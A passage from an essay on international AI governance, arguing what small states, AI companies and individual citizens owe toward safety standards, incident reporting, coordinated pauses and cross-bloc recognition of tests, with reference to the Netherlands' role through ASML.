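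A small state cannot be at fault for failing to create an inspectorate that only the largest states could make work. It can still contribute experts to the scientific panel, report incidents on its own networks and pledge to adopt a common standard when enough other buyers do. It has no duty to accept whatever body a large state offers, and it may ask for a fair vote before joining. But if it refuses to join without a reasonable objection, it can still be at fault, even though it has the right to withhold consent.

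Some smaller states have more influence than their size suggests because they supply something AI developers need, and so they can owe more than states that only buy the finished product. The Netherlands, for example, is home to ASML, which makes equipment for manufacturing advanced chips. According to El Balad's *الصين وهولندا تتفقان على تعزيز التعاون الدولي لتنظيم الاستخدام العسكري للذكاء الاصطناعي*, an Egyptian news report, the Dutch and Chinese foreign ministers jointly support multilateral governance of military AI and a role for the UN. They also agreed to keep talking about export controls, in which the Netherlands has a commercial interest.

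Small states may also have to choose between rival organisations. If China's organisation and a group around the United States each wrote its own safety standard, a country that adopted one might lose access to systems built for the other. Waldron's point about rival schemes gives governments a reason to press both groups to recognise the same tests, perhaps through the UN, before committing to only one of them.

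An AI company cannot found an intergovernmental body, but it can easily obstruct one. At a minimum, it should not lobby against fair safety rules merely because they would cost it money, and it should promptly tell affected governments when its systems cause harm. Even if Simmons is right that nobody must obey an institution merely because it is just, a company that endangers people owes them reasonable precautions. The company should also state exactly which competitors would have to pause, and how outsiders would verify this, for it to pause too. If competition law prevents companies from coordinating a pause, they should publicly ask governments for permission.

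Citizens owe much less, because one person can do very little about a treaty. An American voter can ask candidates whether they would support incident reporting and accept inspections on equal terms, and consider their answers when voting. This takes almost no effort, and American voters have more influence over frontier AI than voters almost anywhere else. A Kenyan can press her government to join other countries in setting standards. Someone who would face prison for criticising the government's AI policy has no duty to do so, because the burden would far exceed anything Rawls had in mind. Engineers at the leading companies may know about dangers that no regulator has seen, and if they can report them safely, they have a stronger duty to speak than the rest of us.
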